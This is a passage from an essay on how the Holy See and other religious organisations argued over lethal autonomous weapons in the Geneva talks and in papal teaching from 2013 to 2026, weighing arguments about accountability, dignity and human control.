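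Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known reply. Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, raised the possibility that robots could obey the law as well as human soldiers do without having a human's full moral faculties. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and revenge, which robots do not feel. Arkin (2016), in *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant*, added that if such weapons reduced civilian deaths, there could be a moral imperative to use them, much as Human Rights Watch had said of precision-guided bombs in towns. In a published debate, he limited his proposal to high-intensity wars between states and to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the Korean demilitarised zone. He called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

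In reply, the delegation argued in 2015 that a well-trained officer who is sensitive to human values can do a great deal to limit barbarity. That is true, but Arkin was comparing robots with soldiers as they are, including badly trained ones. The delegation also pointed out that designers of "moral machines" often choose a utilitarian ethics because it is easy to compute, and that being easy to compute does not make it right. This is a good objection to building a moral theory into a weapon, but a weaker one to Arkin's more modest aim of building in the existing law.

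The premise is also out of date as a claim about technology. The delegation assumed in 2016 that even a machine able to reprogram itself "would still follow the rules". Engineers now train systems on examples instead of writing out rules, and these systems can handle ambiguous instructions and exceptions that nobody listed in advance. They can also go wrong in ways their makers did not foresee, so the delegation's worry about unpredictability is better founded today than its worry about rigid rules. The delegation developed this point in August 2021, when it warned that swarms of "kamikaze" mini-drones sent into a city could misidentify targets because of bias learned from limited data, according to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican* (2021).

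Tomasi gave a different answer in 2014. Software that made a weapon comply with the law, "even if possible", would not be enough, he said, because a human being would still have no meaningful part in the decision to kill. He conceded nothing to Arkin, but his argument no longer relied on the premise that machines judge badly. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer recommended the same change to campaigners generally. They advised putting human dignity first, because the argument that these weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers fails once the weapons can.

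### Who answers for a machine

The second premise is that a machine cannot bear responsibility. Nobody in Geneva disputed this, but people disagree over whether it counts against autonomous weapons. Landmines and artillery shells cannot bear responsibility either. They kill without judgement, and a mine may do so years after the war has ended, yet the law holds the people who laid or fired them responsible. Critics can reasonably ask why it should not treat a commander who launches an autonomous weapon in the same way.

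The Holy See's 2015 paper accepted that final responsibility lies with the authority that put the machine to work, citing a legal maxim that a person who acts through another is treated as having acted personally. But it warned that a government accused of killing civilians could blame a software bug, a design fault or jammed communications, and that lawyers already blame technology to deflect responsibility in civilian cases. Officials who expect to escape blame may take less care, or order killings they would otherwise have avoided. This argument is narrower and more convincing than the claim of an "accountability vacuum" in Tomasi's 2014 speech.

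A gunner knows roughly where a shell will land, but a commander who releases a weapon that finds its own targets over a wide area may not know what it will hit, and it is harder to hold somebody responsible for a result that nobody chose. Crux's *Killer robots will make war even more inhumane, Vatican official says* (2018) reported a related argument by Jurkovič about the principle of double effect. This Catholic principle allows an action with a bad side effect only if the person intends the good result and has a proportionate reason to accept the bad one. The principle depends on intention, which a machine does not have. Defenders of the weapon can reply that the commander's intention is the one that counts, as it is with a shell.

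The Holy See could easily answer the objection about landmines, since it had campaigned to ban them. Its record on cluster munitions made the objection harder to answer. The 2008 treaty it helped to write exempts certain shells whose few bomblets each search for a vehicle and fire at it. The 2016 paper defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify and select a target and act against it "without human supervision", and it contains no exemption for weapons aimed at objects. Taken literally, the paper would prohibit shells that the Holy See had accepted eight years earlier. The delegation could have answered that such a bomblet searches a small area for a few seconds and attacks tanks, not people. Mauri confines his own analysis to weapons used against human beings because he considers that case more morally sensitive.

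### Dignity

The third premise applies however capable machines become. Jurkovič said in 2017 that a machine registers a human being as "only a datum". The victim of an autonomous weapon therefore dies without anybody recognising that a human life was at stake. In its 2015 paper the delegation drew on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that moral conscience awakens when one person meets another face to face. It compared armed machines to psychopaths, because neither responds to signs of suffering. It anticipated the objection that engineers could program a machine to detect emotion and imitate empathy, and answered that empathy means sharing another person's burden, not reacting to their expression.

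Soldiers sometimes choose not to kill someone the law would let them kill. Tomasi wanted to protect that possibility, and cited studies of soldiers who showed an innate aversion to taking life. Mauri is sympathetic but notes that no rule obliges a human soldier to spare a legitimate target, so a machine that never spares one breaks no law. He traces the position to the Catholic teaching that God made every person in his image, which gives even an enemy a dignity that nobody may ignore.

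The Holy See did not introduce this argument to the debate. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a critical post on the Red Cross committee's blog, lists others who made it, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings. Several philosophers find the argument unclear. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objects that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, and asks for independent evidence. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, distinguishes several meanings of dignity. She accepts that these weapons can violate dignity in some of these senses, but points out that other weapons do too, and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Artillery fired from twenty kilometres away also kills without a face-to-face encounter.

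Sparrow offers a more careful defence in *Robots and respect*. He concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than its critics admit. But he traces the duty to spare civilians to a deeper requirement of respect between enemies, and argues that autonomous weapons violate that requirement. His argument gives the Holy See a possible answer about artillery. The gunner does not see the victim, but someone has considered whether to fire at those people there, and could have refused. With an autonomous weapon, perhaps nobody has considered those people at all. The answer works only if people really consider the matter before they shell a position, and in many wars they have hardly done so.

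The Holy See's argument is clearest to people who already share the religious belief behind it, but its delegation mostly left God out of its Geneva statements. It spoke instead of circuits, data and responsibility, terms that secular diplomats could also use. Pope Francis later restated much of the argument as a distinction between a machine's choice and a human decision.

### Cheaper wars

Tomasi raised the fourth premise as a question in 2013, when he asked whether drones lowered the threshold for war. By May 2014 he stated as fact that autonomous weapons make war "too easy". A government that loses no soldiers faces less opposition at home, and he considered that opposition a restraint worth keeping. In the 2015 paper the delegation added that cheap surveillance robots might cross borders during a crisis and provoke the other side to strike back.

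The argument that autonomous weapons make war easier to start applies to anything that protects soldiers. Tomasi accepted that a government may legitimately reduce the risks to its own forces, and nobody thinks an army should give up armour so that voters will feel the losses of war. Remotely piloted drones already keep their operators out of danger. The argument is therefore an objection to fighting from a distance, and it gives little reason to ban an autonomous drone while allowing a piloted one. Mauri also notes that arguments about when wars start do not show that it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon against a particular person once a war is under way.

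The 2017 preface, written by two members of the delegation, questioned whether such wars would stay easy to wage. It doubted that two countries would ever be content to let their robots fight each other. An enemy looks for the weak point, it argued, and a nation's weak point is always human life, so a side that could not reach the other's soldiers would attack its civilians. The 2016 paper similarly argued that advanced weapons had failed to defeat terrorism because attackers with simple methods were ready to die. If this is right, governments have a selfish reason to hesitate, but the premise that autonomous weapons make war easy is weaker, because leaders would expect retaliation against their own cities.

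The delegation's worry about proliferation applies better to autonomous weapons. Tomasi said in 2014 that new military technology, "from crossbows to drones", gives its inventors only a temporary advantage. The Church's Second Lateran Council had banned the crossbow in 1139, partly, in Mauri's account, because it let peasants shoot knights. In 2016 the delegation argued that computing improves so quickly that no balance between rivals would last, and each would keep racing to overtake the other. Software is also easier to copy than a missile. The argument has the same weakness as all arms control, since a government that fears an arms race may try to win it.

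### Eleven principles

The expert group agreed on ten non-binding guiding principles in 2018 and added another in 2019, and the Convention's parties endorsed all eleven that November. Several match what the Holy See had been saying. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human, and governments should consider the risk that hackers will interfere with the weapons or that terrorists will acquire them. The 2016 paper had warned of both risks. The introduction to the principles also mentions "relevant ethical perspectives" as a guide to the group's work.

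These matches do not show that the Holy See influenced the text. Human Rights Watch had published its case against the weapons in 2012, and Heyns had raised the subject at the UN Human Rights Council in April 2013, seven months before Tomasi's first speech. The delegation's most likely influence is on the principle against treating machines as human, which the group agreed nine months after Jurkovič warned against electronic personality. But the European Parliament's proposal had given other delegations the same reason to object, and linking the wording to Jurkovič would require a draft or a diplomat's testimony.

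The parties also disagreed with the Holy See about what follows from a machine's inability to bear responsibility. The delegation concluded that machines should not be allowed to kill, whereas the parties concluded in the principles that some human should remain answerable, whatever weapon that human uses. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction" rather than human control, and allow it to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could claim to satisfy this by having engineers test a weapon thoroughly before it is used, but the Holy See, as Mauri reads it, wanted human control in each attack. Another principle asks governments to consider how such technologies might help them comply with humanitarian law, which is close to what Arkin had proposed.

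The first principle affirms that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. Moyes (2019), writing for the British campaign group Article 36, observed that no state had ever argued otherwise. In his view it was a straw man, and repeating it drew attention further away from harder questions, such as where and when different bodies of law apply. The principles contain no prohibition, moratorium or commitment to negotiate, although by October 2019 thirty states wanted a prohibition, according to the campaigners' list that Mauri reproduces. Half of those states were Latin American and none belonged to NATO.

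### The Sixth Review Conference

In August 2021, ahead of the next Review Conference that December, the delegation asked in the expert group for a "cautious and preventative approach". It also cited a new kind of evidence of the public conscience, the growing number of technology workers and entrepreneurs who objected to military AI projects on ethical grounds. The group failed to agree on recommendations in the week before the conference. Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, attributed this to resistance from countries including the United States, Britain and Russia.

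Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Geneva mission, told the conference on 15 December that the Holy See was disappointed. He asked for negotiations on a binding instrument and a moratorium on developing and using the weapons in the meantime. He also asked for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" and explained each adjective. Supervision is adequate if it preserves ethical principles and compliance with humanitarian law. It is meaningful if concern for the human person guides research, development and use even where no specific rule exists, as the Martens Clause implies. It is consistent if the weapon can never contradict the main purpose a human authority has set for it.

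The last of the three adjectives is the easiest to turn into a rule, because engineers can test whether a weapon stays within its orders, and commanders want it to. But a weapon could pass that test while killing people whom nobody had considered individually. Only the first two adjectives address this problem, and they are vaguer, so a government could claim to meet them with almost any procedure.

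The delegation's new request was for an international organisation for artificial intelligence that would protect every country's right to join in "the fullest possible exchange" of scientific and technical knowledge for peaceful purposes. The phrase closely follows Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. The delegation had complained since 2015 that military robots would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and the proposal was a partial remedy. Countries that receive civilian nuclear technology also accept inspections, but Putzer's proposal, as reported, covered only sharing. It was also an odd request to make of the Convention, whose parties meet to restrict particular weapons.

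The Holy See's paper for the conference, CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3, is titled "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", according to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The title of its 2016 paper had referred to arguments for a prohibition. The new title used a phrase already in the expert group's mandate, "normative and operational framework". The delegation still demanded a treaty, but it was now offering material to governments that were willing to regulate the weapons without banning all of them. It was still citing the paper in 2024, and it submitted another for the Review Conference of 2026.

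The conference agreed to neither the negotiations nor the moratorium that Putzer had sought, and its decision did not create a new organisation. The parties extended the expert group for ten days of meetings in 2022, with instructions to consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". They decided this by consensus, which means the Holy See did not block it, just as it had not blocked the weak mandate on cluster munitions in 2006. That year Norway announced a separate treaty process before the conference ended, but no one did so in 2021. The group's two sessions in 2022 produced a fairly short report, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The report affirmed that states are responsible for their wrongful acts, including any that involve autonomous weapons.

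## Other religious bodies on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

The World Council of Churches, a Geneva-based fellowship of Protestant, Orthodox, Anglican and other churches, called for a ban on autonomous weapons before the Holy See did. In the *Statement on the Way of Just Peace* (2013), delegates to its assembly in Busan, South Korea, asked governments to support a "pre-emptive ban" on drones and other robotic weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. The assembly ended on 8 November, six days before Archbishop Tomasi first spoke on the subject in Geneva. The Holy See first explicitly asked for a prohibition in April 2015.

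The request was one of six in the statement, listed between a call to destroy chemical weapons and cluster munitions and a call to cut military budgets. No member church had to act on it. The World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026) lists 356 member churches representing more than 580 million Christians, but few of those Christians can have heard of a single line in an assembly text. No government had as much reason to fear the World Council as Dutch ministers had to fear the Interchurch Peace Council in the 1980s, when it organised churchgoers whose votes they needed.

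### Who went to Geneva

PAX, the successor to the Interchurch Peace Council, has done more on this subject than any other organisation with church roots. It first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, according to PAX's *Killer Robots*. In April 2013, still under the name IKV Pax Christi, it helped found the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots. PAX held one of the nine seats on the campaign's steering committee, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. The other eight members, including Human Rights Watch, the Pugwash scientists' conferences and Article 36, were secular.

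PAX has taken part in the Geneva talks since 2014, and any of the other eight could have made most of its arguments. Daan Kayser, who led its work on autonomous weapons, warned that facial recognition software can misread people of colour, especially when their faces are partly covered (Sadowski, 2021, *Push to ban ‘killer robots’ gets a boost from the Vatican*). PAX also put pressure on companies. Its 2019 survey, *Don't Be Evil?*, ranked 50 technology firms by whether they worked on relevant technology or military projects and whether they had promised not to contribute to such weapons. It rated 21 of them, including Amazon and Microsoft, as of high concern.

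Pax Christi International, the Catholic peace movement based in Brussels, has a disarmament representative at the UN in Geneva. Jonathan Frerichs held the post in 2021. He had earlier run disarmament work for the World Council of Churches and asked church leaders to sign an interfaith declaration against the weapons. The same few people often appear in different roles. Kolade Fadahunsi, a Nigerian Methodist, signed that declaration, directs an institute that endorsed another declaration in 2023, and spoke for the World Council in Geneva in 2024. A small group can sustain work on an issue for a decade this way, but a long list of church bodies may represent the work of a few staff.

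The World Council of Churches joined Stop Killer Robots in 2019. That November its executive committee called on member churches to lobby their governments for a ban, and in 2021 it published a campaign guide for them. On 27 August 2024, while the expert group was meeting, the council held a side event at the UN with Christian, Muslim, Buddhist and Bahá'í speakers. Fadahunsi asked who would carry the sin if a machine killed without human control, which puts the lawyers' question about accountability in religious terms. The council's *Faith communities take a stand against lethal autonomous weapons* reports that forty people took part, including at least one campaign activist.

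Soka Gakkai International, a lay Buddhist movement that began in Japan, joined the campaign in 2018. Its representative at the 2024 event, Hayley Ramsay-Jones, concentrated on biased algorithms, which she expected to do most harm to groups that already suffer discrimination. The movement's longtime president, Daisaku Ikeda, had made a more distinctive argument in 2019, which its *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) restates. He argued that a soldier who recognises an enemy's humanity may hold fire, but a machine will not. He also argued that remorse after a war helps former enemies make peace, and he doubted that anyone would feel it after machines had done the killing.

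The first part is close to what Tomasi said in 2014, but the second is new and concerns what happens after the fighting, which most military lawyers and papal diplomats had left aside. It is also hard to test. Germans who never fired a shot felt remorse after 1945, so people can evidently regret killings they did not carry out. In reply to governments that expect precise weapons to save civilians, the same statement raises the question of whether they would accept the use of such weapons against their own people. A government could consistently answer that it would prefer precise weapons if its cities had to be attacked.

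In Canada, Project Ploughshares, the peace research institute of the Canadian Council of Churches, has followed the Geneva talks through its researcher Branka Marijan. The Canadian Friends Service Committee, the Quakers' peace and service agency, signed the interfaith declaration, as did Quakers in New Zealand. In December 2019 Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. The instruction appeared in an official text and was close to what the campaign wanted. But Mines Action Canada, a secular group, had led the Canadian campaign, and nothing public shows how much the churches contributed.

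### What the joint statements asked for

PAX and Pax Christi International began collecting signatures for the interfaith declaration in February 2014. They launched it in Geneva on 13 November, when the Convention's parties were deciding whether to continue their talks. PAX (2014) reported more than 70 signatories and asked for a stronger mandate, but the parties agreed only to another informal meeting.

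PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists more than a hundred people and about thirty organisations that had signed by May 2015. They included Desmond Tutu; the Catholic patriarchs of Jerusalem and Baghdad; Kjell Magne Bondevik, a Lutheran pastor and former prime minister of Norway; and Thomas Gumbleton, who had helped to draft the American bishops' letter on nuclear war. Despite the title, the only individual signatories clearly from outside Christianity, apart from a few Unitarians, were a rabbi in The Hague, the head of a Shia foundation based in London and a Buddhist monk in Geneva.

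PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* asked governments to work towards a ban on developing, producing and using these weapons. Its signatories' objections were mostly practical. They predicted that the weapons could not properly tell fighters from civilians and that leaders would go to war more readily. They went too far in also asserting that nobody, not even the commander, could be held legally responsible for the weapons' crimes. Five months after the declaration's launch, the Holy See accepted in its own paper that final responsibility lies with whoever puts the machine into operation.

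The next joint text came in February 2021 from the World Council, Soka Gakkai International and the Northern California branch of Pax Christi. They called for an "urgent and firm rejection" of the development of fully autonomous weapons, according to Ekklesia (2021). They were also worried about the use of such weapons in policing, which the Convention does not cover.

Several faith groups in the campaign had formed an interfaith group at a meeting in Costa Rica, and in May 2023 they delivered a statement to the expert group. Their demand had changed to a two-tier approach, like that of the campaign as a whole. The Inter-Faith Group of Stop Killer Robots' *Statement of the Inter-Faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2023) asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that cannot be used with meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. The International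 Committee of the Red Cross had recommended nearly the same division two years earlier. The faith groups also welcomed the fact that a large majority of states at the talks already favoured negotiating a binding instrument. On this point, diplomats and the Red Cross probably influenced the religious campaigners more than the reverse.

Pax Christi International's *“Protect Us All” from this Threat to Humanity* (2023) describes the fifteen organisations behind the statement as Christian, Buddhist and Muslim, but none is an Islamic religious body. The closest is the Sustainable Peace and Development Organization, a Pakistani group whose chief executive spoke at the 2024 side event. Six of the fifteen are based in New Zealand, including a single Presbyterian congregation in Wellington.

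The fifteen also relied on a conviction that machines will never be conscious or feel anything, and claimed that many AI scientists largely agreed. Scientists and philosophers dispute this, but a government can demand that a person decide who dies whether or not it believes machines could be conscious.

In June 2026 the World Council joined a statement that went well beyond autonomous weapons. It called on governments and technology companies to stop using AI anywhere in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. This includes software that only recommends targets, even when an officer approves each strike. The statement had 226 signatories, according to *Genf*, a report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress. The signatories argued that an officer who receives machine-generated targets at a fast pace soon approves them as a formality.

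That argument seriously challenges the Geneva negotiations, because if approval can become a formality, a treaty that requires a human decision before each attack could do little to change the killing. But the remedy went much further than anything governments were discussing, since it would have required armies to give up targeting software they already used. Peter Prove, who directs the World Council's international affairs commission, explained the decision to sign by citing its support for a "pre-emptive ban" on killer robots, a phrase dating from 2013. By the time of the signing, it was doubtful that a ban would come before such weapons were in use.

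In April 2026, twenty American religious leaders wrote to the senior members of the House and Senate armed services committees, insisting that the decision to take a life "must never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026). They pointed out that the Pentagon's rule requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" was vague and that the defence secretary could change it without asking Congress. The request was better aimed than most of the interfaith statements because its recipients could write the rule into law through the annual defence bill.

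### Hiroshima and the Rome Call

The Rome Call for AI Ethics brought together the widest range of religions, but it contains nothing specific about weapons. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, issued it in February 2020. Its first signatories included Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and the Italian government's innovation ministry. They endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Microsoft was able to sign six months after PAX had ranked it among the companies of high concern.

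In July 2024 leaders from eleven religions met in Hiroshima to sign the Rome Call. The academy organised the meeting with Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interfaith relations. Pope Francis sent a message asking the participants to push together for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the US bishops' conference report *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*. The choice of city gave his request force, but the document did not include it, so the Muslim, Jewish and other leaders who signed did not thereby join the demand for a treaty.

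### Dissent and silence

American evangelicals offered the clearest religious alternative to a ban. In April 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. The signatories accepted the use of AI in war under just war principles and thought it might save lives and better protect civilians. They said that humans must oversee or review any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables, and held people fully responsible for what the systems do.

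The statement shares the Holy See's premise that nobody can hand moral responsibility to a machine, but it reaches the opposite conclusion about the weapons. Because "review" can take place after an attack, a commander could satisfy the principle by using a weapon that chose its own targets and reviewing the attack afterward. The statement is also a rare case of a religious body making roughly Ronald Arkin's argument that such technology might spare civilians.

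Some Catholics disagreed with the Vatican too. Robert Latiff, a retired American air force general who teaches ethics at the University of Notre Dame, told Sadowski that a treaty would be worthless because nobody could verify it. He thought existing law was enough, since it requires governments to review the legality of every new weapon, and suggested that the leading military powers agree not to spread the technology. Verification is difficult because a software update can turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one. But governments have largely kept to the Convention's ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors. Latiff's alternative would also require trust between the powers least inclined to trust each other.

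The American bishops' conference said little about autonomous weapons. Its international committee asked for limits on drone strikes in 2015, but by August 2021 it had not specifically addressed autonomous weapons, and it did not do so in detail until its 2026 guidance.

The Russian Orthodox Church matters more, because Russia has done so much to delay the talks. Pax Christi International blamed Russia for leading the resistance in 2023, and Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Russian opposition again weakened the outcome in November 2026. One man from the Moscow Patriarchate, Vakhtang Kipshidze, signed the interfaith declaration, but PAX listed him as an individual and did not list his church among the organisations. The Russian church belongs to the World Council of Churches, which wants a ban, but the patriarchate is not known to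 have asked the Kremlin for one. Its leader, Patriarch Kirill, has supported the war in Ukraine.

No major Jewish, Muslim, Hindu or Sikh organisation appears to have taken a formal position on an autonomous weapons treaty, though individuals from these faiths have signed declarations or joined panels. On 12 June 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held an interfaith discussion of military AI in Geneva. UNIDIR (2026) listed speakers from the World Jewish Congress, Geneva's Islamic Cultural Foundation, a Hindu Vedanta centre and a Sikh university, along with a Catholic theologian and a Buddhist nun. The programme did not include a text to sign. Several governments of Muslim-majority countries have been among the strongest supporters of new rules, but they have argued for them as states. Pakistan, Egypt and Algeria asked for restrictions early on, without any visible push from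 religious authorities.

### The Netherlands, where PAX could lobby at home

PAX could put its case directly to Dutch ministers and members of parliament, and the government answered in writing. In 2015 two official advisory bodies, one on international affairs and one on international law, were preparing a joint report on autonomous weapons. PAX wrote them a brief on why a ban was necessary and what the Netherlands could do. In a policy paper that June, PAX (2015) defined the weapons it wanted to prohibit as those that, "once activated", select and possibly destroy targets without meaningful human intervention.

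In October the advisers concluded in a joint report that the use of autonomous weapons must always involve "meaningful human control". This was the campaign's own phrase, which Article 36 had promoted since 2013 and PAX had repeated in the Netherlands. But the advisers stressed the human role in the decisions that lead up to a weapon's deployment, while PAX wanted somebody to have a say after launch. Under the advisers' version, a commander who chose the area and the type of target before releasing the weapon would already have exercised control.

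On 4 March 2016 the Dutch government (2016) sent parliament its response, signed by the foreign and defence ministers. The cabinet accepted the principle of meaningful human control and did not support a ban. It said that, unlike the cabinet, "most NGOs" and twelve states, including Mexico, Pakistan and Egypt, wanted additional restrictions. It also wanted the discussion of international law to stay mainly in the Convention, noting that every NATO country was a party. In the same letter the ministers replied to a Human Rights Watch report on accountability, as they had promised parliament. PAX (2016) titled its criticism "the cabinet does not see the problem".

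The Dutch government adopted the campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control", but not the policy PAX had wanted it to support. PAX deserves some credit for the phrase's adoption, because it had put its case to the advisers before they reported and the wording matches. But delegations in Geneva had been discussing meaningful human control since May 2014, and Dutch officials attended those meetings, so the advisers could have adopted the phrase without reading PAX's brief.

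D66, a secular liberal party, brought the subject back to parliament in the 2020–2021 session with its *Initiatiefnota Autonome wapensystemen*, a set of proposals for controlling the weapons. The initiative did not come from the Christian Democrats, whose doubters had delayed the missiles in the 1980s. In late 2021 members of parliament asked whether the government would reconsider its position, citing the Red Cross's call for new binding rules (Tweede Kamer 2021). PAX may have helped to put the subject before them, but they evidently found a Red Cross position more useful in a parliamentary question than a religious declaration.

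In June 2022 the Dutch government (2022) responded to a second advisory report, whose title paired regulation with investment. The response was signed by the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, who led the Christian Democrats, and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren of D66. After six years of lobbying, the government still preferred to work through the Convention. The ministers acknowledged that some states and campaigners wanted to move to another forum, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions bans had done, but noted that many parties had little interest in this because of the weapons' strategic importance.

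PAX argued for a ban in its 2015 brief, but its *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* (2023) argued for a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force. PAX told Dutch readers that such a treaty would serve their national security as well as international norms. This was a sensible argument to make to a government that had already accepted the principle, though very different from the slogan PAX's predecessor used in 1977.

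## From Pope Francis to the encyclical of Leo XIV, 2022 to 2026

By December 2021 the Holy See's diplomats had decided to ask governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and to observe a moratorium on the weapons during the talks. They repeated both requests in 2024 and 2025 with little variation. Over the same years the argument behind the requests gained authority inside the Church, because Popes Francis and Leo XIV made much the same argument in a peace message, a speech to heads of government, a doctrinal note and an encyclical. An archbishop's statement in Geneva, by contrast, sets out the policy of one party to a treaty, and few Catholics ever hear of it.

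### Choosing and deciding

In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis asked for an international treaty to regulate artificial intelligence. That June he spoke about the subject at the G7 summit in southern Italy. He was the first pope to address the group, as Tulloch noted in *Pope to G7* (2024).

Pope Francis (2024), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis*, described AI as a tool that, unlike a knife, is not always under its user's control, because it can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make its own choices on the way to a goal. In these "algorithmic choices," as Francis called them, the machine picks among several possibilities using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. He said that human beings can decide as well as choose, and he described deciding as a more strategic act that requires practical evaluation. He connected this ability with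 *phronesis*, the Greek word for practical wisdom. The Geneva delegation had based its 2015 paper on the same idea, which it called prudence.

Francis concluded that people must always keep important decisions for themselves, and he gave weapons as his example, saying that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". He asked the leaders to reconsider developing lethal autonomous weapons and to "ultimately ban their use", with tighter human control as a first step.

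That sentence is stricter than the distinction before it. Suppose a commander sends a weapon over a town to find and kill enemy fighters. A government could claim that the human decision is intact because the commander decided to attack, but the machine still chooses which men die. The distinction alone might allow this weapon if the commander had weighed the matter properly, whereas the sentence rules out even the machine's choice and so forbids the weapon.

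In the same speech, Francis discussed programs that help judges decide whether to let a prisoner serve a sentence at home by predicting whether the prisoner will offend again. Such programs rely on categories such as ethnic origin and credit rating, and he objected that people are "capable of surprising us by their actions". He did not apply this objection to weapons, but it also applies to a weapon that searches for people who match a profile, since a man carrying a rifle may be on his way to surrender. Francis also said that generative AI develops no new concepts and only rearranges what it finds, which is no longer true. His rule about weapons does not depend on that claim, because it concerns who should answer for a death.

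Ten weeks later, on 26 August, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, quoted the speech's sentence about machines to the expert group at the weapons talks. In *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (2024), he also reminded delegates of the difference between a "choice" and a "decision". He welcomed the chair's use of both "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the rolling text, but wanted a clearer common understanding of the two terms. The pope's distinction offered one, in which an officer exercises judgement only by weighing the values and duties at stake as well as the likely results.

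Balestrero was more accommodating than the pope. He supported the chair's plan to follow the two-tier approach, prohibiting systems wholly incompatible with international humanitarian law and restricting those partly incompatible with it. He also cited Austria's conference on autonomous weapons, held in Vienna that April, as evidence of a growing public conscience.

The distinction between deciding and choosing would be hard to write into a treaty, because an inspector can check whether an officer approved a strike but cannot easily check whether the officer decided or merely chose. An officer who approves a program's list of targets as a formality is doing something close to what Francis said machines do. The distinction is therefore also an argument against some attacks that a person formally approves, which may be more than Balestrero intended when he used it to argue about autonomous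 weapons.

### A phrase travels from Geneva to Rome and back

In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI that Francis had approved and ordered to be published. Paragraphs 98 to 103 deal with war. The departments repeated his call for a prohibition on using autonomous weapons, and objected that these weapons make war easier to wage and so undermine the principle that it must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence. They also reported the fear of some AI researchers that the technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, but considered its misuse by people with bad intentions a more pressing danger.

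The note made the diplomats' position part of the Church's formal teaching on AI, and one phrase can be traced from one to the other. In Geneva, Balestrero said that human beings have a "unique capacity for moral judgement and ethical decision-making" that no set of algorithms can replicate, citing the paper his delegation had submitted to the 2021 Review Conference. Francis used nearly the same words in his peace message, and the two departments quoted them in paragraph 100 of the note. Vatican diplomats then began to cite the note as their authority.

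In September 2025, Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the Holy See's foreign minister, spoke at a UN Security Council debate on AI that South Korea had called and opened to states outside the Council. Francis had died that April, and the cardinals had elected Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States. In its statement, the Holy See (2025) supported an immediate moratorium and a binding instrument that would keep decisions over life and death under "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use. Gallagher also said that technology that replaces human judgement in such matters crosses "inviolable boundaries that must never be breached". He warned that AI in nuclear command and control would add unknown risks to already fragile deterrence. The Holy See's mission raised AI-driven military systems again at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according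 to BusinessDay.

In February 2026 another Vatican diplomat, Monsignor Daniel Pacho, addressed the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which has long been unable to agree on a treaty. Crux (2026) reported his complaint that the stalemate had deprived the conference of its reason for existing. He again called for an immediate moratorium. According to LiCAS News, he also asked the conference to look for ways to verify how countries use emerging weapons. This was useful because critics of a treaty had long objected that nobody could check whether governments were obeying it.

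Pacho said that when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, the burden of responsibility disappears along with human judgement. The delegation had been more careful in its 2015 paper, warning only that governments would try to evade responsibility, a claim easier to defend against a military lawyer.

### The weapons passages of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo signed his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 15 May 2026 and published it on 25 May. Arms Control Today's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) calls it the first encyclical to deal extensively with AI and the first written in English. Most of the encyclical concerns work, truth, power and human relationships. Leo presented it himself, which popes do not normally do, and told the audience that AI needed to be "disarmed". He compared this with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament, and said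 that AI, like nuclear energy, should serve everyone. By "disarming" he meant freeing the technology from domination and exclusion as well as from killing.

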